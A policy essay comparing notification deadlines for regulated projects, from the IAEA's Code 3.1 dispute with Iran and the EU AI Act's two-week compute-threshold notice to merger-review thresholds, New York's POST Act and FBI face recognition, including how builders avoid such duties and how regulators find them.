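Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Each state's safeguards agreement sets out general principles, and more technical documents called Subsidiary Arrangements contain the working details. Code 3.1 of these arrangements specifies when a state must send the IAEA design information about a new facility.

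Iran's agreement, in force since May 1974, requires this information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters the facility. Under the original Code 3.1, this meant that the state normally had to send it at least 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material for the first time.

In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, changed the rule. Under the modified Code 3.1, a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first. It must then send fuller information as the project moves through definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning.

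Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, writes that the agency had found 180 days too short to plan and prepare its inspections. Inspectors also need to see a plant while it is being built. They check the design partly to make sure that the builder has not included a route for removing nuclear material unnoticed, which is easier to find before walls and machinery cover it. South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1* notes that verification becomes harder once reactors or centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) reach the final stages of construction.

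The original rule also allowed a state to secretly bring an enrichment plant very close to operation. The state could build the halls, install the centrifuges and announce the plant only six months before the uranium arrived. Since the state set the arrival date, it could keep the plant secret for longer by postponing delivery.

The modified rule closes that gap but is harder to enforce because it depends on when a government decided to build. The arrival of uranium leaves records and physical traces, and a satellite can photograph a building site, but a decision may be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting. An outsider who finds a half-finished plant still has to work out when the government made that decision.

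### The dispute with Iran

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, when the original rule still applied to Iran. Under that rule, Iran did not have to submit design information until 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material, so building it in secret did not in itself breach Code 3.1. Iran agreed to the modified rule in a letter of 26 February 2003.

Four years later, on 29 March 2007, Iran told the IAEA that it would go back to the 180-day version because its parliament, the Majlis, had never ratified the change. The head of the IAEA replied the next day that a state could not do this on its own.

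The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) describes the reversal's effects at two sites. Iran had publicly announced a power plant at Darkhovin but sent no design information for it. At Arak, where a research reactor was under construction, Iran refused to let inspectors verify the design, arguing that the old rule did not yet justify a visit. The legal adviser answered that Code 3.1 governs when a state sends information, while a separate article gives the agency a continuing right to check what it has received.

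On 21 September 2009 Iran told the agency about a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. Whether the notice was late depends on which rule applied. The plant had no nuclear material or centrifuges yet, so Iran was probably ahead of its deadline under the 180-day rule. Under the modified rule, the notice was due when Iran decided to build. The United States said construction had begun before Iran's letter of March 2007. If so, the notice was at least two and a half years late, and Iran had missed the deadline while it still accepted the modified rule itself.

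Iran later resumed applying the modified rule, after concluding a nuclear agreement with six world powers in July 2015 (outlined in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). It stopped applying the rule again on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule. In 2023 Iranian officials announced sites for new reactors and the start of construction. The agency received no early design information for any of the reactors, so it followed the plans through a government website and a vice-president's speech.

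In the most recent case, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the visit never took place. In February 2026 the agency asked again to examine the design, and offered to do so in Tehran if the site was unsuitable. Iran replied that the plant had come under illegal military attack. Iran had written a few days earlier that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" in the circumstances.

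The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex where the agency also thinks Iran has stored much of its most highly enriched uranium. The first inspection failed because of the war, but Iran's notice had given the agency just one day. If Iran had sent notice when it decided to build, the agency would have had months or years to see the designs and locate the site.

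In a resolution adopted on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, the IAEA's board stressed that Iran has a legal obligation to apply the modified rule. In September the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. It did so, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), because Iran had failed to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Late notice was part of the background, but the agency has never treated late notice alone as serious enough for a referral.

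### Whether a state can suspend the rule alone

The agency's argument rests on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which provides for the Subsidiary Arrangements and allows the government and the agency to change them by agreement. It contains no procedure for either side to change or suspend them alone. The European Union took the same view in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026).

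Acton, a nuclear-policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, also rejects Iran's argument about ratification. Iran's parliament never ratified the original 1976 arrangements either, so by Iran's reasoning the 180-day rule would have no force. Iran had also accepted other changes without asking parliament, including tighter monitoring as the Natanz plant grew.

In *The Qom Enrichment Facility*, the law professor Joyner (2010) makes a better argument for Iran by questioning whether the Subsidiary Arrangements are legally binding. An international document is a treaty only if the parties intend it to be one. Iran's safeguards agreement entered into force only after Iran had met its constitutional requirements, which include parliamentary approval of treaties. The Subsidiary Arrangements needed no such approval, and officials could change them by exchanging letters. Joyner infers that Iran probably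 regarded them as guidelines. If so, Iran's only binding duty was to provide information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived, and none had arrived at Fordow.

Joyner admits that outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Iran and the agency have not published the arrangements or the letters. He also concedes that if the arrangements are a treaty, the ordinary law of treaties supports the agency, since one party normally cannot suspend a two-party treaty unless a clause allows it.

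Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, leans towards the agency's view. He points out that the safeguards agreement refers to the arrangements throughout and would mean little without them. The agreement also mentions their entry into force, an odd phrase for a set of guidelines.

The agency has the stronger case on suspension. The safeguards agreement, which Joyner accepts is binding, requires both parties to agree to any change in the arrangements, so Iran needed the agency's consent even if the arrangements are not a treaty in their own right. Joyner's fallback argument is also weaker than it looks, because "as early as possible" does not mean "at any time beforehand", and a government that is already digging could have given notice sooner.

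Iran has a stronger case on how serious the breach was. The agency's own legal adviser wrote in 2009 that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the arrangements, but that it was difficult to call it a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. For about 22 years, the agency had accepted that the 180-day rule met the "as early as possible" requirement, and more than 60 states with little or no nuclear material were still not bound by anything like the modified version. The adviser added that a finding of non-compliance does not oblige the board to take any particular action.

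A regulator that wants early notice should put the deadline in the main law. The IAEA put its deadline in a technical annex, which made the rule easy to improve in 1992 but gave Iran grounds to dispute it for almost twenty years.

### Two weeks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act itself sets the deadline for AI models. Under *Article 52*, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission "without delay" and within two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". In practice that condition is the 10^25 threshold, so the two weeks can start when training crosses it or when the developer knows that it will.

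The difference is large, as the 70-day training run from the previous section shows. The developer's 16,000 chips together perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 5.5 × 10^23 a day. At that rate, the run reaches 10^25 operations in about 18 days. The costs below again assume $2 per chip-hour.

| Day of the run | Training compute so far (FLOP) | Spent so far | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days before | 0 | None on the run | Developer commits the chips and knows the model will cross |
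| 0 | 0 | None on the run | Training starts; notice due, counting from knowledge |
| 18 | 1.0 × 10^25 | $14 million | Model crosses the threshold |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10^25 | $25 million | Notice due, counting from the crossing |
| 70 | 3.9 × 10^25 | $54 million | Training ends |

If the deadline is counted from when the developer crosses the threshold, notice is due 32 days after training starts, when the developer has already used nearly half its budget. If it is counted from when the developer knows it will cross, notice is due around the start of training, or earlier if the developer knew sooner. A developer that settled its plans three months ahead would have to notify about eleven weeks before training.

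A faster cluster makes the late deadline worse. With 160,000 chips, the developer would cross the threshold in less than two days and finish the same run in seven. A notice filed two weeks after the crossing would arrive on day 16, nine days after training ended.

Article 52 leaves some doubt about which date governs. It names two possible starting points but, unlike Modified Code 3.1, does not add "whichever is earlier". A developer might therefore argue that it complies as long as it notifies within two weeks of crossing the threshold. That argument would probably fail, because it would make the words about advance knowledge redundant and because the developer must in any case act "without delay". The Commission's explanations also support the earlier date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers to notify when developing a model with systemic risk. PPC Land's *EU clarifies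 AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the duty extends to the planning phase because developers of large models have to allocate computing resources in advance.

A developer that notifies early may have difficulty supplying the required information. The notice must include information showing that the model "has" met the requirement, which is impossible before training, so the developer will have to submit a plan and an estimate instead. A developer that wants to claim an exception has no model to test at that stage and can only compare its design with existing ones.

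### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study published by the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) try to determine when a developer knows how much compute a model will need. They set out six points at which the developer learns more about that amount.

| Point in development | When it usually comes | Main drawback for notice |
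|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Very high uncertainty |
| Design of the model | 1 to 3 months before | Compute estimates still rough |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Methods may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Developer has already committed significant resources |
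| End of training | 2 to 6 months after the start | Too late to prevent anything |

Under one proposal, the notice falls due when the developer commits resources. By then the developer has finished its small experiments, fixed the design and reserved the chips, so it can estimate the compute reliably, but it has not yet used most of it. The notice would state the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the method behind the estimate, so that officials could repeat the calculation themselves.

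The study is less precise about how much warning this would give. Its table puts the commitment of resources between a few days and two weeks before training. Its summary puts the final decision on compute three to four weeks before, and elsewhere estimates that developers are sufficiently certain one to three weeks before. The differences matter because Article 52 allows up to two more weeks for notification. A developer that knows four weeks ahead must notify at least two weeks before training starts, but one that knows only three days ahead has until day 11. In the 70-day example, it would have used 16 percent of the compute by then.

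These periods are all short compared with the nuclear rule. The IAEA found six months too short to prepare inspections of a plant, while under the AI proposal a regulator would get at most a month's notice before training. An AI regulator may need less time because it doesn't have to arrange inspections at a foreign nuclear site, but it would still have to understand the plan, ask questions and read the answers.

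The lead time a regulator needs depends on what it plans to do with it. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up its tests and assign experts. That regulator must receive notice at least four weeks before the model is finished. In the 70-day run, even a notice on day 32 would leave it 38 days. The same notice would come too late for a regulator that wanted to discuss whether the developer should train the model at all, or on what data.

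Regulators can also learn less from an early AI notice than from an early nuclear one. The drawings of an enrichment plant show how many centrifuges it will hold, and so roughly how much uranium it could enrich. A training plan shows how much compute the developer will use, but not what the model will be able to do. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that information from before training may have limited value for assessing risk. One remedy they mention is to make developers predict how their models will score on tests. A regulator could compare the predictions with the results and impose further requirements on developers that predict badly. This seems the most useful addition to the proposal, because it would give officials a prediction about the model itself to question before training begins.

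### Deciding when a developer is reasonably certain

It is harder to establish when a developer knew something than when a payment was made or uranium was shipped. Erben and colleagues ask regulators to set clear standards for "reasonable certainty" that a model will cross the threshold, but they do not propose a percentage or a test.

The question hardly matters for most large models. To stay below the threshold in the 70-day run, the developer would have to stop before day 19 or run its chips at about 10 percent of their peak speed instead of 40 percent. A developer that reserved 16,000 chips for ten weeks could not plausibly say it did not expect to cross the threshold.

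The difficulty is with models near the threshold. Suppose the developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the same chips, which takes about 22 days. The run never crosses the threshold if the developer stops it four days early because the results disappoint, or if utilisation turns out to be 33 percent. Before training, the developer could honestly believe that the run would probably cross, without being certain. If the law required near-certainty, the two weeks would start only at the crossing on day 18, and the notice could arrive ten days after the run had ended.

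A simple rule would rely on the developer's own plan. If the reserved chips, at their expected utilisation and for the reserved time, would perform more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer would have to notify the regulator, but could withdraw the notice if the run fell short. Officials can check a reservation against contracts and invoices more easily than they can establish what an engineer believed. The developer would sometimes give notice of a model that never crossed the threshold, but would only have filled in a short form unnecessarily.

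This test would not work for every method of training. Some developers may come to update a model continuously, so compute builds up over months with no single start. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should notify when it commits to a training programme it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. Large-scale later training raises a similar problem, because a developer can reuse an existing design and skip much of the planning. It may go from an idea to a finished model so quickly that several of the six points fall in the same week.

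### What early notice costs

The earlier the deadline, the more notices will concern projects that change or never happen. A company planning its infrastructure a year ahead may not know how large the model will be or whether it will find the money. The US Commerce Department proposed that developers report the training runs they planned for the next six months, which would have included some runs that were later cancelled. A government can likewise decide to build a reactor and abandon the plan before pouring any concrete. Officials waste some of their time reading such notices closely, and may stop doing so after seeing many projects collapse.

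Late notices are accurate, but the developer has much more to lose by the time they arrive. On day 32 of the example, a serious objection would put $25 million of completed training at risk, whereas an objection two weeks before the start might cost the developer a cancellation fee. The developer will therefore resist a late objection harder, and an official will need stronger evidence to justify it. Better evidence is available by day 32, because there is a partly trained model to test.

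Staged notice removes the need to choose a single date. Modified Code 3.1 calls for a preliminary design first and fuller details later. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice when the developer settles its compute, a more detailed one after training, and another when the model is final. A report partway through would also make sense for a long training run, because their scheme leaves two to six months between the first and second notices, which is when the developer spends the money.

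## How builders avoid or escape the duty

A well-chosen deadline has no effect on a builder who does not comply with the duty or falls outside it. Builders can stay just under a threshold, split a project, describe it as something else, use an exemption, build first and notify later, or put the capability where the law does not apply. Some of these routes are illegal, but many are lawful, and a builder may take one by accident or without knowing the duty exists.

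### Staying just under a threshold

The best evidence comes from company mergers, because there are thousands of them and their prices are often public. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, US companies must tell the antitrust authorities about large mergers and wait for a review before completing them. In 2001 the main threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted many mergers.

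In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change as a natural experiment. He compared the newly exempt mergers with those above $50 million, which companies still had to report. Within each group, he also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. A boom or recession might affect small deals differently from large ones, or competitors differently from other firms, but only the exemption should produce an extra rise in mergers between competitors below the new threshold. The data covered more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011.

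Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the rise at 324 a year, which is large relative to the sample's 10,302 newly exempt mergers between competitors, or about 570 a year. The companies bought in ten years of these extra mergers had combined annual revenue of about $53 billion. The estimates barely changed when Wollmann excluded deals above $150 million or software companies.

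Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts the method but doubts that the extra mergers did harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, which is often far broader than a real market. The authorities blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, too few to show whether more harmful mergers were getting through. The cost of a review may also have deterred harmless deals. Wollmann concedes that the study cannot weigh the harm against the savings. A later study of the same change, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, also associates it with a shift towards deals within one industry, though the response differed sharply between goods producers and services.

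The companies in Wollmann's study may simply have used an exemption Congress gave them. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) looked for deliberate avoidance and found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the values that trigger review. The contracts for these deals tended to give the parties more room to assign a low value. Afterwards, the buyers and their competitors raised product prices.

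Counts of deals near a threshold can mislead because people like round prices. Wollmann's appendix records 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in any of four narrow price bands around it. But since 2005 the threshold has risen with national income, so it rarely falls on a round number, and a cluster of deals just below it is harder to explain without deliberate avoidance.

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) studied drug companies that buy a potential rival's project and then shut it down. The paper used the $200 million threshold, adjusted each year, instead of the $50 million one, because a merger between the two figures is exempt from notification if the smaller company has less than $10 million in assets, as young drug companies usually do. Deals clustered just below $200 million, but only when the buyer already had a drug or project that overlapped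 with the one it was buying.

They then compared what happened to drug projects in deals up to 5 percent below the threshold and up to 5 percent above it. As a check, they repeated the comparison at $150 million, which is not a legal threshold.

| Outcome by June 2017 | Just below | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Real threshold: drug launched | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Real threshold: project discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% |
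| False threshold: drug launched | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| False threshold: project discontinued | 88.9% | 93.0% |

Only the differences at the real threshold were statistically significant. If the gap arose because slightly cheaper projects are less promising, a similar gap should have appeared at the false threshold. However, the groups may be small. The percentages just below the real threshold match a group of 56 projects with a single launch, and in a group that size, one or two more launches would have closed much of the gap.

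Mergers are a fair comparison for other notification duties because any builder facing a notice, a wait and a possible refusal has a reason to stay below the threshold. The size of the effect probably differs, though. Two companies can change a deal's value by rewriting a contract, whereas a plant can get below a chlorine threshold only by holding less chlorine. Training compute is somewhere in between, because the operations are physical but the developer chooses how to estimate their number.

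The incentive to avoid notifying also depends on what the authority can do with the notice. US antitrust authorities can challenge a merger, but the revoked reporting requirement for AI training gave officials no veto, so developers had less to gain by avoiding it. Avoidance would be hard to detect statistically among AI models, because only dozens exceed 10^25 FLOP and a cluster just below that figure could easily be chance.

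Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold and requiring less of the builders just above it. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, a summary of his later research, Wollmann suggests a simpler form for small deals. Lowering the threshold this way would let fewer harmful deals fall below it, without requiring a full filing from every small company.

### Staying below by reducing the danger

A plant that cuts the chlorine it holds on site from 12 tonnes to 9 drops below Seveso III's 10-tonne threshold, and its neighbours are safer. This serves the law's purpose even if the manager only wanted to avoid the paperwork. The gain is smaller if the plant uses as much chlorine as before and takes more frequent deliveries, because some of the danger moves to roads and railways, which the directive mostly does not cover.

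Similarly, a Quebec employer can probably avoid the 60-day notice for biometric databases by storing each fingerprint template on the employee's own card, which also leaves no central collection for a thief to steal.

When a project falls below a notification threshold, the regulator needs to check whether the danger fell along with the measured number. Lowering the purchase price of a drug company by 2 percent does not help patients who lose a competing medicine. Training an AI model more efficiently is harder to judge, because it can reduce the compute without reducing what the model can do, but developers also have good commercial reasons for it unrelated to the law.

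### Splitting a project

Companies can also build a large business through many purchases that are each too small to report. In the US dialysis industry, about 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only around half of those changes were reportable. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so a local market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. One can buy the other and become a monopoly in a deal far below the national reporting threshold. For most of the period, a company could buy a rival chain of a dozen clinics or more without notifying a regulator.

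Wollmann compared how often the Federal Trade Commission made buyers sell clinics after reportable purchases and after purchases exempt from reporting. The rate approached 90 percent for reportable purchases that would have left a market highly concentrated. It stayed near zero for exempt purchases, even when they created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patient survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and hospitalisation rose by 4 points from 64 percent.

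The effect on patients is the same whether or not buyers split their purchases on purpose, which Wollmann does not show. He estimates that making every dialysis merger reportable would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the authorities $10 million. The $10 million excludes companies' filing costs, so the true ratio of benefits to costs is lower, though probably still high.

Laws usually counter splitting with an aggregation rule, which adds the pieces together before comparing them with the threshold. Seveso III's sum rule does this for different chemicals on one site. For mergers, a law could add up a buyer's purchases in the same industry over several years. The builder would then have to keep records of each piece, and the law would have to define how closely pieces must be related to count as one project.

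### Describing a new tool as an old one

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner then has 45 days to consider the comments and publish a final policy. If the police only enhance an existing technology or find a new use for it, they can attach an addendum to the existing policy, so whether they must publish a draft 90 days ahead depends on whether the technology counts as new.

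The New York City police issued 36 policies, some of which covered a whole group of related tools. In *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the city's Department of Investigation, whose inspector general oversees the police, found that the police had largely complied with the requirement to publish policies. But grouping allowed them to add a new tool to an existing group and use it immediately, without telling the public or the City Council. The police replied that many tools in a group worked the same way and that the act did not require an inventory. The inspector general thought this reading went against the act's intent.

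Vague descriptions also made the policies hard to enforce. Many policies used the same general wording on who could see the data and how long the police would keep it. The inspector general could not meaningfully check whether the police were following such policies, and so could not carry out the full audit the act required.

The police introduced five more tools in 2023 without issuing a new policy for any of them. On 11 April they announced three of the tools, including a robot dog called Digidog, and issued five addenda to existing policies. The Legal Aid Society complained that the tools were new and that the public should have had a chance to comment.

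The inspector general mostly disagreed with that complaint. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), addenda were appropriate for four of the tools: a security robot, a device that attaches trackers to moving vehicles, and two smartphone applications. The resulting policies still lacked required information. Only Digidog needed its own policy, and the police had covered it under their policy for "situational awareness cameras" without even an addendum. The report proposes that a group policy should cover only tools with substantially similar capabilities and uses, and should name each one. Under that standard, the police could replace one camera with a similar model without writing a new policy, but they could not cover a walking robot under a camera policy.

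In April 2025 the council passed three amendments (New York City Council, *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency*, 2025). They require the police to give the Department of Investigation a list of their surveillance technologies, write more detailed policies, publish a policy on face recognition and audit its use every year (citymeetings.nyc, *Legislation on NYPD surveillance technology oversight*, 2025). The duty to provide the list is in *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (New York City Council, 2025), which took effect immediately after the mayor returned it unsigned on 12 May. The list deals directly with grouping, because an inspector can compare it with the published policies and find tools that none of them names.

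The NYPD has since separated some of the groups. Its *POST Act* page lists revised policies dated 4 February 2026, including four described as "de-grouped". Three cover types of remote-controlled robot that used to come under the camera policy, and the fourth covers trackers fired at vehicles. The page does not explain the change, so the amendments may not be the only reason for it. It also lists no separate comment period for the four policies.

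### Using an exemption

Some exemptions are far broader than their purpose justifies because they rely on a poor measure. US merger law uses the book value of a company's assets in some of its tests, but accounting rules keep most intangible assets, such as the results of a company's own research, off the books. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) found that thousands of acquisitions went unreported as a result. The drug companies with less than $10 million in assets benefited from the same weakness, since a company can be worth $190 million to a buyer because of one promising drug and still have few assets on its books.

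The buyers could use this exemption without disguising anything. Legislators could close the gap by using the purchase price, which reflects what the buyer thinks the drug is worth. More generally, they could require builders to claim an exemption instead of applying it to themselves, so that the authority has a claim to check. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that thinks its model is an exception to the compute threshold still has to notify the Commission and then make its case.

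### Building first and notifying later

The US introduced merger notification because companies were merging before the government could intervene. Before 1976, rivals completed "midnight mergers" quietly, hoping to combine their operations so thoroughly that no court could easily separate them. Stapp recounts how El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. Congress responded by requiring notice and a waiting period before mergers, so that the authorities could act while the companies were still separate.

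US rules on federal databases require notice but do not delay a project in the same way. An agency must assess the effect on privacy before it develops or buys technology that handles personal information, and it must publish a notice when it creates or changes a system of records about people. In May 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the FBI and its parent, the Justice Department, had been years late with these documents for face recognition.

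*Face Recognition Technology* (Goodwin 2019), testimony for GAO, gives the dates for the FBI's photo-search system. The FBI published an assessment of the planned system in 2008, on time. It began a pilot in December 2011 without updating the assessment, and made more than 20,000 searches during the pilot to help investigations. The Justice Department approved a new assessment only in September 2015, about three years and nine months after the pilot began and five months after the system became fully operational. The records notice describing the system's face recognition abilities followed in May 2016, according to Nextgov's *FBI lax on facial recognition privacy, watchdog says* (2016). By then the database held more than 30 million photos.

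A second FBI unit, FACE Services, runs face searches for the bureau's own agents. It started work in August 2011, but the department did not approve its assessment until May 2015. The FBI almost certainly knew about the duty, because its own preliminary check in 2012 had concluded that the unit's log of personal information needed a full assessment.

The Justice Department disputed some of this, arguing that its privacy practices went beyond what the law required, according to GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2017). It agreed to publish a records notice but denied that the law required one, much as Iran disputed whether it had to give notice of its Fordow plant. The department later blamed the late assessments on long rounds of revision. That may be true, and GAO did not accuse officials of hiding the system on purpose. But the public could not read the drafts, and the FBI kept running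 searches while officials revised them.

The legal remedy is to prohibit use of the system until the builder has given notice and the standstill period has ended. The duty also has to cover significant changes. The FBI's first assessment came early enough, but it described a system still under study, and people needed to know about the later changes.

### Putting the capability elsewhere

FACE Services also shows how a builder can gain a capability without holding the photos it relies on. The unit can search, or ask others to search, databases belonging to the State Department, the Defense Department and 21 states. Goodwin reports that these and the FBI's own system together contained more than 641 million photos in April 2019. Many were of people who had applied for a driving licence or a visa. A duty triggered by the number of faces an organisation stores would have missed most of the 641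 million.

The FBI does not seem to have arranged its searches this way to avoid notice. US law did require an assessment, because the duty covers new uses of information technology as well as new databases. Legislators elsewhere can also cover new uses by placing the duty on whoever uses a capability, wherever it is stored.

The EU AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, so a developer that sells in Europe cannot escape the duty to notify by training its model in another country. A developer can still avoid the duty by keeping its model out of Europe, even though the effects of a dangerous model may cross borders.

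### Routes open to AI developers

Lawyers and policy analysts have described several ways an AI project could fall outside a compute-based duty. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written while California's SB 1047 was pending, discusses spreading training across several sites, combining smaller models, and using a large model to train a smaller one. All of these have ordinary engineering uses, so using one does not prove that a developer meant to avoid the law.

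| Route | Why the duty may not apply | Drafting answer | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing training between runs or entities | Each part may be below the threshold | Add related runs together, across companies | Deciding which runs are related |
| Building on another model's outputs | The new model needs less training of its own | Count the compute used to produce the outputs; test capability | Test results come late |
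| Shifting effort to later training stages | Some counts cover only the main run | Count all training; require updated notices | The model may cross the threshold after its design is settled |
| Keeping a model for internal use | A duty tied to release never begins | Tie the duty to training or internal use | Outsiders cannot see the model |
| Relying on a research exemption | Product development can look like research | End the exemption at a set amount of compute | Large academic projects lose it too |

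Definitions already differ on the later stages of training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that training compute estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and the later improvements that the EU counts. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

SB 1047's fixed compute threshold would have covered more changes to the largest models than the EU's threshold, which is about a third of the original model's compute. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU threshold is about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, eleven times SB 1047's. Either threshold could miss a series of smaller modifications unless the law adds them together.

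President Biden's order defined a reportable computing cluster as one located in a single data centre, according to Harned. SB 1047 used the same capacity figures but dropped that condition, so its definition also included clusters that spread training across several sites.

### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a literal reading, a developer could train a model far above 10^25 FLOP and test it for months with no duty to notify the Commission until release.

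The main argument against reading the law to exempt everything before release is that Article 52's two-week notification period can start before or during training, when the model cannot yet be on the market. Such an exemption would leave the deadline with almost no effect. The Commission's guidance on the planning phase also supports this argument.

Defenders of the exemption can reply that legislators wrote it broadly and that a duty backed by fines should not rest on inference. They can also argue that developers may test a model more freely if experiments do not trigger legal duties. But a short notice about a training run hardly restricts testing, so this second argument is stronger against rules on how developers conduct tests than against the duty to notify.

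For a model that the developer intends to sell, the case for early notice seems stronger, because Article 52 specifically addresses timing. The question is harder for a model that the developer keeps for itself. The act's preamble says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. A preamble can help interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the question remains open.

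The act has a separate exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company that plans to sell its model would struggle to meet that condition. The exemption for testing before release does not cover tests of AI systems in real-world conditions, although it may be unclear when an experiment on a company's own network counts as such a test.

Legislators could settle most of the dispute by adding one sentence stating that the research exemption does not affect the duty to notify. Developers could still experiment, and the Commission would know which large models they were experimenting on.

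### Drafting against avoidance

The simplest anti-avoidance clause forbids builders from arranging a project to escape the duty. US merger law has one. Wollmann explains in an appendix that the law prohibits companies from manipulating a deal's value, assets or sales to avoid notification, and assumes that the penalties would be very large. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart nevertheless found 40 percent more deals than expected just below the thresholds. To enforce the clause, an official must discover an unreported deal, then prove why the parties chose its price.

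A clause based on the result is easier to apply. It could treat several training runs as one if they contribute to the same model, whatever the developer's reasons for separating them. It would also exempt safer designs, such as a plant that holds less chlorine, but still cover a plant that only moved the same chlorine into rail cars next door.

Applying the duty to a whole corporate group prevents a developer from avoiding it by splitting a project among subsidiaries. California's frontier AI law partly does this by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. A group-wide duty does not help when the companies are unrelated, like the many small businesses that use one Chinese supplier to store face data. In such cases, the law would also have to place a duty on the supplier.

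No list of ways to avoid the duty will be complete, so some laws let the regulator designate a builder who falls outside the ordinary trigger. The EU Commission has this power, and US chemical-security officials used to have it. Harned points out that the Commission can rely on benchmarks and other technical indicators of capability. With this power, a regulator can reach a project even if it avoided the trigger in a way nobody foresaw when the law was drafted.

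The dialysis mergers show the risk of relying on such powers alone. Exempt companies did not have to notify the authorities of a merger, but a merger of any size was illegal if it harmed competition, and the authorities could challenge it. Wollmann estimates that exemption still made enforcement about 90 percent less likely, because officials rarely learned of the mergers in time. The Commission would have the same difficulty with an unreported AI model, especially one that its developer never released.

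## How regulators find builders who did not notify

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company, a farm supplier in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The company had not sent the Department of Homeland Security the form that the chemical-security programme, CFATS, required. The department learned that the site held ammonium nitrate only after the explosion.

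A regulator can't find builders who did not notify it by searching its own files, so it has to rely on information from others, such as another agency, a supplier or an employee.

### What officials knew about West

In 2012 the company reported 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to Texas on a form meant for emergency planners. It also reported 110,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, a poisonous gas that farmers use as fertiliser, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*. States did not routinely pass their emergency-planning forms to federal agencies, so the department did not receive the Texas form. The EPA knew about the ammonia, but its accident-prevention rules did not cover ammonium nitrate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates how workplaces store ammonium nitrate, had last inspected the site in 1985, according to ISHN's *EPA's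 failure in West, Texas explosion is outrageous, says senator*.

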